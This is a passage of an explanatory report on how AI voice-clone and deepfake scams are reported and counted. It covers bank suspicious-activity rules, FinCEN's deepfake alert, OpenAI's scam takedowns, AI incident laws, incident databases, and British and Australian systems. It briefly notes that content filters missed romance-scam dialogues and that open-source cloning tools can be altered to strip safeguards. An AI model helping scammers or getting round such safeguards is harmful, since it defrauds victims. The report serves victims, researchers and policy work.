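A bank or an AI company can notice a scam that no victim has reported. A US bank must tell the Treasury about suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more, but it is not allowed to tell the victim that it has done so. An AI company may have the scammer's account details and everything the scammer typed, but no general US law requires it to report ordinary fraud. The European Union, California and New York have newer laws on AI incidents, but these would not cover the $9,000 bail call either.

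### When a bank must file a report

Banks file suspicious activity reports with FinCEN. The rule appears in eCFR's *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, part of the US government's online code of regulations. It applies to any transaction or attempted transaction of at least $5,000 if the bank knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that:

- the money comes from crime, or someone is trying to disguise where it came from
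- someone designed the transaction to evade the bank reporting rules
- the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose or is out of character for the customer, and the bank knows of no reasonable explanation

The $9,000 wire is large enough to report. At 1 p.m. the mother's bank may see only an unusual payment by a customer who confirms that she wants to make it. After she calls at 3:05, her bank has good reason to suspect a crime, and so does the receiving bank once her bank contacts it. The two banks can file reports separately or together.

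Most scams take less than the reporting threshold. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and a bank doesn't have to report a single payment of that size, though it may choose to. But the threshold also applies to payments added together. If twenty victims each send $500 to the same account, the receiving bank can see $10,000 in suspicious deposits, even if none of the victims complains. Complaint databases are most likely to miss this kind of scam.

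A separate rule sets the threshold for money-transfer firms at $2,000. Del Mastro's four payments averaged $1,350, so a firm that handled only one of them may have had no duty to report it.

A bank must file within 30 days of first detecting the suspicious facts, or within 60 if it has not identified a suspect. If the crime needs immediate attention, the bank must also phone law enforcement at once. These deadlines suit investigators, who may spend months on a case, but are far too long for a victim who needs a freeze within hours. Filing the report doesn't start a recall or the Kill Chain, so the mother still has to ask for the recall and file with IC3 herself.

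### Who can read it

Banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the 2025 fiscal year, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). These reports cover every kind of financial crime, not just scams. Staff at 464 law enforcement, regulatory and national security agencies can search FinCEN's collection, which also includes routine reports of large cash transactions. They ran 2.5 million searches that year, and federal agencies that have linked the data to their own systems ran another 61 million.

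These filings seem to support investigations more often than they start them. At the criminal investigation arm of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax agency, 88.6% of new cases that year had a main subject who appeared in the filings, but only 11.7% began with a filing.

Banks cannot search the collection. Another part of the law lets them share suspicions with each other, and over 7,200 institutions have registered to do so. But only about 65,000 of the year's suspicious activity reports, or 1.4%, mentioned such sharing. Two banks that hold accounts for the same voice-clone ring may therefore each report only part of its activity to FinCEN.

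### Why the victim never learns of it

A bank may not disclose a suspicious activity report, or anything that would reveal that one exists. If a victim sues her bank and subpoenas the report, the bank must refuse and tell FinCEN about the request. Government agencies may not release these reports for private lawsuits either. The secrecy stops suspects from learning that a bank has noticed them, but it applies to everyone involved in the transaction, including victims.

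Such an exception would be difficult to apply, because a bank can't always tell a victim from an accomplice. For example, a woman who forwards money from strangers to an online boyfriend is moving stolen funds, but she may believe everything he tells her. Some victims told the Associated Press that banks had abruptly frozen or closed their accounts. If a bank had filed a report about one of these customers, it could not have told that customer.

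The mother can still ask for the records of her own wire, since the secrecy covers the report, not the payment. She can also affect what the report contains by telling the bank about the voice. Otherwise, its staff will know only that she sent money to a stranger and regretted it. If she had a recording, she could offer the bank a copy, which IC3 would not have accepted. A bank must keep a report's supporting documents for five years and give them to investigators on request, so the audio might survive there.

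### The deepfake alert and its search term

In an alert on 13 November 2024, FinCEN asked financial institutions to include the term "FIN-2024-DEEPFAKEFRAUD" in reports connected with deepfake fraud, both in a field for notes to FinCEN and in the written account of what happened. FinCEN (2024) said it had seen a rise since 2023 in reports describing suspected deepfakes.

The alert is mainly about forged identity documents. Criminals used AI to create or alter the photos on driving licences and passports, then opened bank accounts with the forgeries. They used some of these accounts to collect money from other frauds, including payments that victims were tricked into making. Banks often caught the forgeries by re-examining the documents a customer had supplied when opening the account. For instance, a reverse image search may show that the customer's photo comes from an online gallery of AI-generated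 portraits.

FinCEN briefly mentions cloned voices in family-emergency scams, but none of its nine warning signs concerns what a victim heard. One is a photo in which the customer looks much too old or too young for his date of birth. Another is the customer's use of a webcam plugin during a live identity check, which can let him play a prepared video. The sign most likely to help with the bail call is a burst of rapid transactions in a new account, which only the receiving bank could see.

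Banks could add the search term to reports about the bail call for two unrelated reasons. The mother's bank might add it because she described a cloned voice. The receiving bank might add it because the "lawyer" had opened his account with an AI-generated passport. A count of marked reports would combine these two uses of AI, much as the FBI's AI descriptor combines cloned voices with fictitious trading bots. But the count would include AI-generated identity documents, which victims never see and so cannot report.

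FinCEN does not appear to have published such a count. Its review of the 2025 fiscal year lists the alert without saying how many banks used the term. The review also gives the amounts that foreign partners froze for each type of fraud, including $18.6 million for phone scams, but has no category for AI. As of June 2026, FinCEN's list of its studies of bank reports, *Financial Trend Analyses*, included ransomware, mail theft and fentanyl but nothing on deepfakes or AI.

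The alert has not lapsed, since FinCEN's *Dating or Defrauding* (2026) still refers banks to it for filing instructions. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026) discusses AI in fraud more generally in a short special section, and describes AI as a newer tool for creating fraudulent messages, identities and websites.

FinCEN can turn bank reports into published figures. In 2026, it released a study of 33,904 reports about suspected cryptocurrency investment scams, which involved about $12.7 billion. The study covers reports from 8 September 2023 onwards. FinCEN issued an alert about these scams that day, so the study may well have relied on the alert's search term. The study came out more than two years after the alert. If a study of the deepfake term took as long, it would not appear until 2027, when scammers might be using quite different methods.

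### What an AI company can see

An AI company's records can include the user's account, what he typed, any files he uploaded and what the model produced. For a voice service, that means the voice sample, the script and the finished audio. The company can't normally see the phone call, the victim's payment or any messages the scammer sent elsewhere and didn't paste into the service.

Scammers paste a lot of material into AI chatbots. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a romance scam, which OpenAI named "Date Bait", that targeted young men in Indonesia and very likely operated from Cambodia. Paid social media advertisements led the men to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist for a dating service. Human scammers, with help from ChatGPT, then pressed the men to complete "tasks" that required larger and larger payments.

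The scammers also used ChatGPT for office work. It produced daily reports listing each victim and his "kill" value, the amount they hoped to take in a final payment. A few users gave their occupation as "scammer" when they asked for tax advice.

OpenAI therefore had something close to the scammers' own business records, with details from many victims that no single complaint would contain. It still could not confirm that anyone had paid. The records suggested hundreds of targets at a time and thousands of dollars a day, but workers may exaggerate to their bosses, and OpenAI had no bank records to check. It banned the accounts. In its description of the case, OpenAI says it is committed to working with the authorities and other companies, but does not mention warning the men on the list.

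Banning the accounts also left much of the operation in place, because it ran through other companies. OpenAI thinks targeted advertising was a key reason the scam attracted people, but it controls neither the advertisements nor the bank accounts that received the money. It adds that offenders may use different AI models for different stages, in which case each AI company sees only part of the operation.

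The other scam case in the report, "False Witness", was a recovery scam aimed at people who were already trying to get help. The scammers posed as lawyers, US law enforcement and IC3 itself. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages, but also to make a fake New York bar membership card and bogus confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. A victim who had signed one might well think she was forbidden to report the scam.

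OpenAI does not say that either investigation began with a victim's report. Victims' complaints may have helped indirectly with the second scam, because the FBI and at least one impersonated law firm published warnings about it, but OpenAI doesn't explain how it found the accounts. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) had earlier described bans on networks, probably from Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that also used its models for scripts, impersonation and translation. Such case studies are good evidence of how scammers use AI, but they can't show how common this is, because the company chooses which cases to publish and knows only about the scammers it has caught. It probably misses many, because the content filters Gressel and colleagues tested flagged none of their romance-scam dialogues.

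US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline. They have no comparable general duty to report fraud, so an AI company that discovers a list of scam victims largely decides for itself whether to tell the police, the victims or the public.

### Can a victim reach the company behind the voice?

A victim seldom knows which company to ask. Nothing in the mother's phone call identified the software that produced the voice. Even if she guessed the right company, it would need something to search for. If she had a recording, the company could compare it with audio its users had generated, or look for a hidden marker if the company adds one and the phone line has not destroyed it. Without a recording, she could offer a sample of her son's real voice and ask whether anyone had uploaded it, but the company would have to be able and willing to run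 that search.

Tracing has worked for at least one well-known recording. In January 2024 the voice-cloning company ElevenLabs suspended a user over a robocall that imitated President Biden, after a security firm analysed the audio. But that call went to thousands of voters and made national news, so experts had a copy and a reason to study it. Experts are unlikely to do the same for a private call to a parent who did not record it.

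A scammer can make a clone with open-source software on his own computer, where no provider keeps a log. FinCEN warns in its alert that users can alter such tools to get around their safeguards.

If a company finds a matching account, it will probably give the user's details only to investigators with a legal order. A victim with a recording should therefore tell the police about it, as well as contacting any company she suspects. The company may be able to close the account before the police can identify its owner.

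### The complaint about Speechify

A consumer group can challenge a voice company's safeguards without tracing any particular call. On 27 July 2026, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked the FTC and state attorneys general to investigate Speechify, which offers AI voice cloning. In a complaint prepared with UCLA law students, the group alleges that users can clone a voice from seconds of audio and that Speechify relies on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox" to verify consent. The group argues that this breaks the FTC Act, state consumer protection laws and laws on digital forgery.

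If the description is accurate, the safeguard is very weak, because a scammer who would lie to a mother that her son is in jail would also tick a box saying he has the son's permission. But these are allegations, and the group's announcement does not connect Speechify with any identified scam.

The announcement also cites the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to impersonation scams in 2025. That FTC total covers impostors of every kind, including those who used no AI, so it doesn't measure the harm done by voice cloning, let alone by one company's product. Investigators could learn more from Speechify's own records, such as those showing how often it has closed accounts for fraud and whether it can match a recording to a user.

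### Do the AI incident laws cover the $9,000 call?

Three recent laws require some AI companies to report incidents to a government body. The table compares their main terms and applies them to the bail call.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most costly to train | Developers of frontier models |
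| Trigger | A serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to health or property | A critical safety incident, such as harm from a catastrophic risk | A critical safety incident |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Can the public report? | Not under Article 73 | Yes | Yes |
| Starting date | August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or later | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
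| Does it cover the bail call? | No, a voice generator is not normally a high-risk system | No, the harm is far too small | No, for much the same reason |

#### The EU's Article 73

The duty falls on companies that provide high-risk AI systems, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) explains. A company outside the EU can be a provider if it sells its system there, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), so an American voice company could come under the Act. But ordinary voice generation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers fields such as employment, education and access to essential services.

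The EU's 2024 list also leaves out two kinds of software that a bank might use against scammers. One detects financial fraud, and the other checks that customers are who they claim to be. If a cloned voice fooled the AI software that a Paris bank uses for phone security, and a customer lost money, the software's maker would therefore normally have no duty to report it under Article 73.

The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date for the reporting rules. Amendments to the Act that came into force on 27 July 2026 did not change the general starting date, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), but they postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, as Cuatrecasas'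 *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* sets out. Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before those dates.

The 2024 text gives providers 15 days to report a serious incident after they learn of it, with shorter limits for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Reports generally go to national authorities. Under the amendments, the AI Office, an EU body, will receive some of them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A member of the public who thinks a company has broken the Act can complain to a national authority, but cannot file an incident report under Article 73.

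#### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train models with enormous amounts of computing power, which makers of voice-cloning tools are unlikely to do. These developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to a bill analysis by the California State Assembly. Some reportable incidents involve stolen model files or a developer's loss of control over a model. The one closest to fraud is harm from a catastrophic risk, which another analysis for the California Legislature describes as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

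The statute's definition of catastrophic risk covers theft by a model, including theft by deception, if the model acts without meaningful human supervision and a single incident causes more than $1 billion in damage. Losses in all the complaints that the FBI labelled as AI-related in 2025 totalled $893 million, which would fall below that threshold even if they counted as one incident. The bail call also does not meet the supervision condition, because a man ran the scam and used the voice clone as a tool.

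The law requires a reporting mechanism for the public as well as for developers, according to the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models*. The state's emergency services office (Cal OES) accepts confidential reports from both through an online portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. The mother could report her case, but it would not meet the definition of a critical safety incident. The office must review developers' reports but may choose whether to review the public's.

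The office also reports on the incidents to the Legislature and the Governor. It must leave out anything that would compromise public safety or a developer's trade secrets, according to the statute's text on Counsel Stack, a legal database.

#### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. Amendments had brought it closer to California's law and given New York's Department of Financial Services the power to write and enforce detailed rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The department also regulates banks, so from January it will oversee both AI developers' incident reports and many of the banks that scammers use. The Act's reporting duty does not require it to connect those reports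 with its oversight of banks.

New York gives frontier developers 72 hours to report, much less time than California does, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The shorter deadline makes no difference to ordinary fraud, because New York's law, like California's, is about critical safety incidents.

The public will be able to report in New York as well. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists what the reporting form must cover, including the date, a short description and the reasons the event counts as a critical safety incident. The mother could give the date and describe the call, but she could not give a valid reason why it qualifies.

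## What do AI incident databases collect, and can a victim add a case?

A victim can add her case to the AI Incident Database, but she needs a public account of it, such as a news story. The entry won't recover her money or start an investigation. It may help other people recognise the method, because anyone can read the database, unlike complaints to the FBI and the FTC. The database lists few scams. Its editors added 49 entries about scams and impersonation worldwide in the six months to July 2026, while the FBI labelled 22,364 complaints as AI-related in 2025.

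### Who runs the databases, and where the cases come from

The AI Incident Database is a project of the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit. It covers all kinds of AI harm, from robotaxi crashes to invented court citations. Editors take cases from public submissions and their own searches, and had catalogued 1,618 incidents by the end of July 2026. An incident can have several news stories or documents attached, and McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) put the total of these at over 5,000 in January.

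The AIAAIC Repository, which Charlie Pownall started in 2019, also takes cases from the news and the public. AIAAIC stands for AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies, so the repository can include a system that people object to but that has not clearly harmed anyone. It held more than 850 cases in 2022, but that figure is too old to compare with the others. An earlier survey by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found only two organisations actively collecting AI incidents from the public, journalists and watchdogs.

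The OECD's monitor uses only news coverage. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service, Event Registry, processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related groups into incidents, in which AI led to harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could, and discard the rest. The models also classify each article separately, and the majority label applies. Another model uses three of the articles to write the title, the summary and details such as the country. The OECD doesn't verify the stories.

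In November 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed about 18,935 incidents and hazards. These include scams, but also an airline's job cuts and a law professor's deleted lecture notes.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies cases from the AI Incident Database and collects none of its own. Software from a company called Arcola AI reads the database's reports and sorts them by type of risk, cause and severity. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* puts the tracker's size at 1,600 incidents, but adding that number to the database's total would count nearly every case twice.

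| Database | Source of cases | Who classifies them | Size | Can a victim submit a case? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Submissions and editors' searches, mostly of news | Human editors | About 1,600 incidents (July 2026) | Yes, with a public source |
| AIAAIC Repository | News and submissions | Human editors | Over 850 cases (2022) | Yes |
| OECD monitor | News articles | Language models | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) | No, though the OECD plans to allow it |
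| MIT tracker | The AI Incident Database | Language models | 1,600 incidents | No, it sends people to the AI Incident Database |

### From the form to a published entry

If a local television station interviews the mother in the invented bail case and puts the story online, she or anyone else can submit it to the AI Incident Database. They can paste the link into a box on the database's website or fill in a longer form, which editors process first. The form asks for the story's web address, title, author, dates and text, and for the date of the incident, but it has no field for a wire receipt or a recording.

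An editor first searches for an existing entry, because further reports of the same incident belong with it. A new entry needs a specific event, some harm or near harm, and an AI system that helped cause it. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. This is hard to judge when a caller imitates a relative and asks for bail money, since people ran that scam long before voice cloning. The victim need not have lost money, because a transfer that a bank employee stops at the last moment counts as near harm.

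The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and tags who built the AI system, who used it and whom it harmed. If the evidence is uncertain, the title should include a word such as "reportedly". These checks establish that the entry matches its source but don't verify the source's claims.

Atherton and McGregor also want editors to check that a source says the material was AI-generated, not just that AI was suspected. Few victims of voice cloning could meet that rule if it were applied strictly, because they rarely have a recording. Editors don't seem to have applied it strictly to Del Mastro's case, since at least one headline about her call said only that AI was suspected.

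If no journalist covers the bail call, the mother can post about it publicly on social media and submit the post. The guide ranks such posts last among acceptable sources, and an editor must be able to preserve or corroborate the post. Her IC3 complaint wouldn't qualify because it isn't public.

A victim whose case is already in the database can still improve the entry. For example, anyone could submit Del Mastro's Senate testimony to correct the date of her call, which is ten days late in the entry. Under the guide, editors should use the date of the harmful event when they can establish it.

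### What a victim gains and what she risks

The main benefit of submitting a case is a lasting public record that researchers, journalists and other victims can find. The AI Incident Database had over 400,000 active users in 2025. It does not appear to refer victims to anyone who could help them. Its *Contact and Follow* page lists contacts for collaboration and for problems with the code, and its editors' guide has no procedure for sending a case to a bank, the police or a support service. A victim should therefore finish reporting the fraud to her bank, IC3 and any platform involved before she considers submitting a case.

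The main risk is publicity. The guide advises editors to leave out a private victim's name when it adds nothing, and to use a tag such as "elderly scam victims" instead. But the database keeps the full text of the attached news story, so the victim's name may remain there even if the news outlet later removes it. At least one title, from summer 2026, gives a man's full name, his county and the £140,000 he lost, which could help someone target him with a recovery scam.

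People can submit anonymously, and anonymous contributors have supplied 156 new incidents. However, submitting anonymously doesn't hide whom the linked story is about. The website has a page for viewing submissions, so a victim should assume that strangers can read hers before an editor does. Somebody reporting a fake intimate image should never submit the image's web address, because the entry could lead more people to it.

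### How many entries concern fraud or deepfakes?

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) reports that 27 of the 148 incidents editors added between May and July 2026 (18%) concerned scams, impersonation or the tools behind them. In the previous three months, 22 of 109 did (20%).

The share is larger if it includes deepfakes made for other purposes. The summer batch had another 12 incidents about synthetic sexual images and 12 about privacy, identity and other misuse of synthetic media. Including them would bring the total to 51, or 34%. Many of the 25 political incidents also involved fake videos or images. The MIT AI Risk Initiative attributes about half of all incidents in the database to systems that generate video, voices or images.

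An older breakdown in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* put 329 incidents, roughly 27% of those it then covered, under "fraud, scams and targeted manipulation". That category is broader than fraud.

At the pace of those six months, editors add about 100 scam incidents a year. The FBI labelled about 230 times as many complaints in one year. That ratio understates the difference, because the FBI's figure comes from one country's complaint system, while the database's new entries come from many countries and sometimes describe events from years ago. Only a handful of the 27 summer titles place the victim in the United States.

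### How 5,000 victims became one entry

Incident 1256 is a single entry about deepfake investment advertisements that defrauded 5,000 Swedish investors of 500 million kronor. If each investor had complained to an agency like IC3, the agency would have received 5,000 complaints.

Under the database's rules, editors may treat a coordinated campaign as one incident, and add a separate entry for a victim only if that case has its own documented details and would be useful to find. Atherton and McGregor warn against creating an entry for every post, transaction or target.

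A scam that no one writes about publicly never becomes an incident, because editors have no public account to attach. Statistics don't qualify either, because an incident has to be an identifiable event or a bounded series of events. So the FBI's count of AI-related complaints would not be an incident, even though it represents far more victims than most entries do.

The OECD's monitor can combine even more cases into one entry. The OECD's *Cybercriminals Weaponize AI for Global Phishing and Deepfake Scams* (2026) covers phishing and deepfake scams around the world, with losses in the billions of dollars. But the monitor gathers articles about an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that it is likely to list later coverage as a separate event. A long-running court case might therefore produce several entries about one fraud.

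### What gets into the news

Most of these databases include a scam only if a journalist has covered it. A fake video of Elon Musk makes a better story than a well-written phishing email, and Atherton listed five incidents involving Musk's likeness in the batch from November 2025 to January 2026. Journalists may also stop covering a familiar method, such as calls that use a cloned voice to ask for bail money, even if it is becoming more common.

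Changes in press attention can look like changes in harm. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reported that incidents of malicious AI use had risen eightfold since 2022. Atherton told the magazine that the general rise in incidents partly reflected closer media scrutiny of AI. The OECD sorted media reports into 14 themes and found that some took up a growing share of coverage, while others came and went or declined. It also found that incidents had fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seemed to be getting more attention.

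Language also affects which cases the database records. In early 2026 Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for cases the database had missed. He found fake medical advertisements from Bulgaria and Croatia from 2024, and a 2023 scam video that used the footballer Luka Modrić. Local readers could have known about these scams more than a year before the database recorded them.

A later search affected the figures even more clearly. About 15 of the 148 incidents in the summer batch concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton explained that he had deliberately worked backwards through Kosovo's local coverage, and warned against reading the cluster as a measure of how often harm occurs there. The database credits him with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total, so his choices about where to search can shift the figures this much.

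### How consistent are the labels?

Even experts disagree about how serious an incident was. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research separately classified the same 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

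The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' answers with the agreed ones. On severity, cause and broad type of risk, several models matched the agreed answers at least as well as the reviewers had initially matched each other. Four models did worse than chance on the risk levels in the EU's AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model matched or beat the reviewers' initial level of agreement on all five classifications.

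That result is encouraging but weak, because the researchers tested the instructions on the same 10 incidents they had used to improve them. With so few cases, changing one answer moves some scores by 10 percentage points. The pilot can't establish how reliably the software separates fraud from other harms, so readers can't infer much from small changes in the tracker's fraud share.

The OECD's automated labels sometimes contradict the text beside them. In November 2026 the monitor listed a warning by Hyderabad's police commissioner about AI-assisted cyberattacks. According to the summary, hackers are using AI agents, "resulting in significant financial fraud". Yet the monitor classifies the event as a hazard, with the explanation that no harm has yet occurred.

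Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 750 incidents in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* lists 29 criteria for describing an incident, intended to make records from different countries comparable. The OECD's monitor already uses some of them, such as the country, the industry and the people affected. The framework sets out what organisations should record, but victims can't file reports through it. Shared criteria would make databases easier to combine, though two people could still rate the same harm differently, as MIT's reviewers did.

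### What the open records add

Anyone can download the AI Incident Database and check an entry against its sources. The entries also describe methods that the FBI's published tables don't show. In the summer batch, at least three titles are about callers who imitated a relative's voice. Two others are about scammers who used AI-generated images of missing dogs to demand vet payments from owners in Florida, in January and April 2026.

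Incident records often don't identify the AI tool used. More than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. Atherton said coverage of scams on Facebook or Instagram implicates their owner, Meta, but doesn't identify the software that made the fake.

Because the database covers many countries, it can also connect cases that national agencies would see separately. In an Australian incident from January 2024, a deepfake of the businessman Andrew Forrest promoted a supposed investment platform called Quantum AI. The same name appears in an Irish incident from June 2026, which involved a fake video of the prime minister, Micheál Martin. The shared name doesn't prove that the same people ran both scams, but it gives investigators a reason to compare them.

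In one case, the database drew attention to a pattern before official figures did. On 2 February 2026, Atherton wrote that deepfake-enabled fraud had become "a default business model", and newspapers including the Irish Examiner reported the analysis under headlines about "industrial" deepfakes. The FBI published its first count of AI-related complaints two months later. But officials at FinCEN had already warned banks about deepfake fraud in November 2024. Atherton also drew the conclusion from a reading of 108 new incidents, not from an estimate of how common such fraud was.

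The database's longer history may be more useful than that one early warning, because the FBI has no AI count from before 2025. In MIT's classifications, the share of incidents involving fraud, scams and manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, though some of that increase probably reflects what journalists covered and where editors looked.

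## How do other countries collect victims' reports?

Britain, Australia and Singapore involve banks in scam reporting more than the United States does. British victims can claim refunds from their banks, Australia adds banks' records to victims' complaints, and Singapore's police work alongside bank staff. None of the three appears to publish a count of reports involving AI.

### Britain: a police report and a refund claim

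Victims of fraud or cybercrime everywhere in the UK except Scotland report to a single service, Report Fraud, which the City of London Police runs online and by phone. It replaced Action Fraud on 4 December 2025, according to the Serious Fraud Office's *Report Fraud* (2025). The new service includes specialist victim support and a system that every police force can use to analyse reports. Fraud and cybercrime make up roughly half of all recorded crime in the UK, according to The Paypers' *City of London Police launches national Report Fraud service*.

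Victims who were tricked into sending money can also go to their bank. Since October 2024, UK banks have had to refund victims of this kind of fraud, known as authorised push payment (APP) fraud. The limit is £85,000, though a bank may pay more, and a bank can refuse a customer who was grossly negligent, as The Independent's *£173m returned to APP fraud victims in first year* explains. The sending and receiving banks share the cost, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). The rule doesn't cover international payments.

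If the mother in the invented bail case had lived in London and sent the same sum, about £6,700, to another UK account, her bank would probably have had to refund her, whether the voice on the phone was a clone, a human mimic or a recording. In the United States, she probably has no right to a refund.

The European Union is close to adopting a narrower right to refunds. On 1 December 2026, a committee of the European Parliament approved rules that would make banks refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank, according to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026). The final vote is due on 14 December. As described, the rules would not cover a scam by someone posing as the son's lawyer.

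### How refunds affect reporting

Many American victims who stay silent doubt that reporting would get their money back, but British victims have much better odds of recovering theirs. Banks returned 88% of the money that customers claimed in the first year of the reimbursement rule, up from 66% in the same period a year earlier, according to *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims* by the Payment Systems Regulator, which oversees UK payment networks. Banks resolved 84% of claims within five days. Victims got back £249.6 million in the year to March 2026 (Payment Systems Regulator, 2026).

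A refund claim also leaves better records than a complaint to the police alone. The victim has to explain the scam to her bank, and the receiving bank has to check the customer who received the money because it may owe part of the refund. The police learn of the case only if the victim or a bank reports it to them.

It is hard to tell whether the rule has made victims more likely to come forward. Banks received about 126,000 claims in the first year, fewer than before, which the regulator attributes partly to better prevention. Claims could have fallen even if a larger share of victims reported, because there may have been fewer scams. There is little sign that refunds have made customers careless. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of caution in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Paypers' *Lenders reimburse GBP 173 million in APP fraud claims under new regime*.

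The 88% figure covers only claims under the rule. UK Finance, the banks' trade body, counts more kinds of payment and account. It found that victims got back 62% of the money lost to APP fraud in the first half of 2025 (FF News, 2025). The lower figure is a better guide for someone who doesn't yet know whether the rule covers their payment.

### What British regulators learn from the claims

Because banks have to account for refunds, the regulator can compare them. In data for 2024, the highest and lowest refund rates among the 14 largest banking groups differed by 61 percentage points (Payment Expert, 2026). The regulator cited that gap to justify the mandatory rule, saying that victims' outcomes had depended on which bank they used. No US agency could make the same comparison from victims' complaints, because it would need to know about every claim a bank received, including those it settled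 privately.

The banks also record where scams begin. About 66% of APP cases started online and 17% through phone networks, according to UK Finance (2026). At the end of 2026, the Payment Systems Regulator plans to publish data on which platforms scammers used to reach victims. Banks have an interest in these figures because they pay the refunds and want the government to hold social media companies responsible. In its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), UK Finance accepts that the rule has improved outcomes for victims but calls for the largest platforms to face the toughest duties.

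Even with detailed data, it is hard to tell whether fraud is rising or falling. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, evaluated the refund policy for the regulator, which announced that payment fraud had fallen by £73 million. But Seers reported for Reuters that UK Finance's total for APP fraud rose 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Frontier dated each scam by the payment, while UK Finance uses the date the bank closed the claim, so its 2025 total includes some scams from 2024. Losses could also have fallen among payments the policy covers while rising among those it doesn't.

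UK Finance blames AI for part of the increase, saying it has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals. That is plausible, but the loss figures don't show whether AI contributed. City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026) treats the large share of cases that begin online as a reflection of AI use, but a scammer can also post a fake listing for concert tickets online without using AI.

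### Australia: five sources, one total

Australia has several places to report scams, but one body, the National Anti-Scam Centre, combines the reports. It opened on 1 July 2023 within the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC). It runs Scamwatch, a website where people can report scams whether or not they lost money. Victims who want the police to see their case use a separate site, ReportCyber. They can get free support from a charity, IDCARE, and they still have to contact their bank about the money.

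The National Anti-Scam Centre's annual report, *Targeting scams* (2026), combines these sources with data from the companies regulator, ASIC, and from the Australian Financial Crimes Exchange (AFCX), a non-profit through which banks share information about fraud.

| Source | Reports in 2025 | Share with a loss | Losses (A$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scamwatch | 200,675 | 14.1% | 334.8 million |
| ReportCyber | 58,876 | 52.4% | 774.2 million |
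| AFCX | 202,943 | 98.4% | 842.3 million |
| IDCARE | 47,589 | 33.3% | 535.8 million |
| ASIC | 1,565 | Not available | 135.0 million |
| Duplicates removed | −30,125 | | −438.1 million |
| Total | 481,523 | | 2.18 billion |

The table shows how much a country misses if it relies on a public complaint form. Nearly all AFCX reports involve a loss, while most people who report to Scamwatch have only seen an attempt. Reports of attempts are still useful because they can help get a scam website removed before anyone pays.

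The Centre finds duplicates between Scamwatch and ReportCyber by looking for reports with the same name and the same loss. It can't do this with AFCX data, which contain no names, and it acknowledges that some overlap between AFCX and ReportCyber probably remains. Its figure of 274,577 reports with a loss appears to be the sum of the four sources that provide such counts, with no duplicates removed.

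None of the tables has a category for AI. The Centre mentions AI as one possible reason reports to Scamwatch fell by 19.6% in 2025, because more sophisticated scams are harder to recognise and report. It also lists better blocking of calls and texts, more places to report, and fatigue with reporting as possible reasons. A fall in reports could therefore mean that scams have become rarer or that they have become more convincing.

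The Centre both collects information and passes it back to companies and the police. By the end of 2025 it had more than 40 data-sharing arrangements, including with banks, telecoms companies, platforms and cryptocurrency exchanges. It also sets up temporary teams, called fusion cells, that each work on one kind of scam. The team on romance scams referred 1,004 suspicious transactions for investigation or blocking. After police raided a call centre in Manila, the Centre warned more than 5,000 Australians whose details the police had found there.

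### Did the Centre cut Australia's losses?

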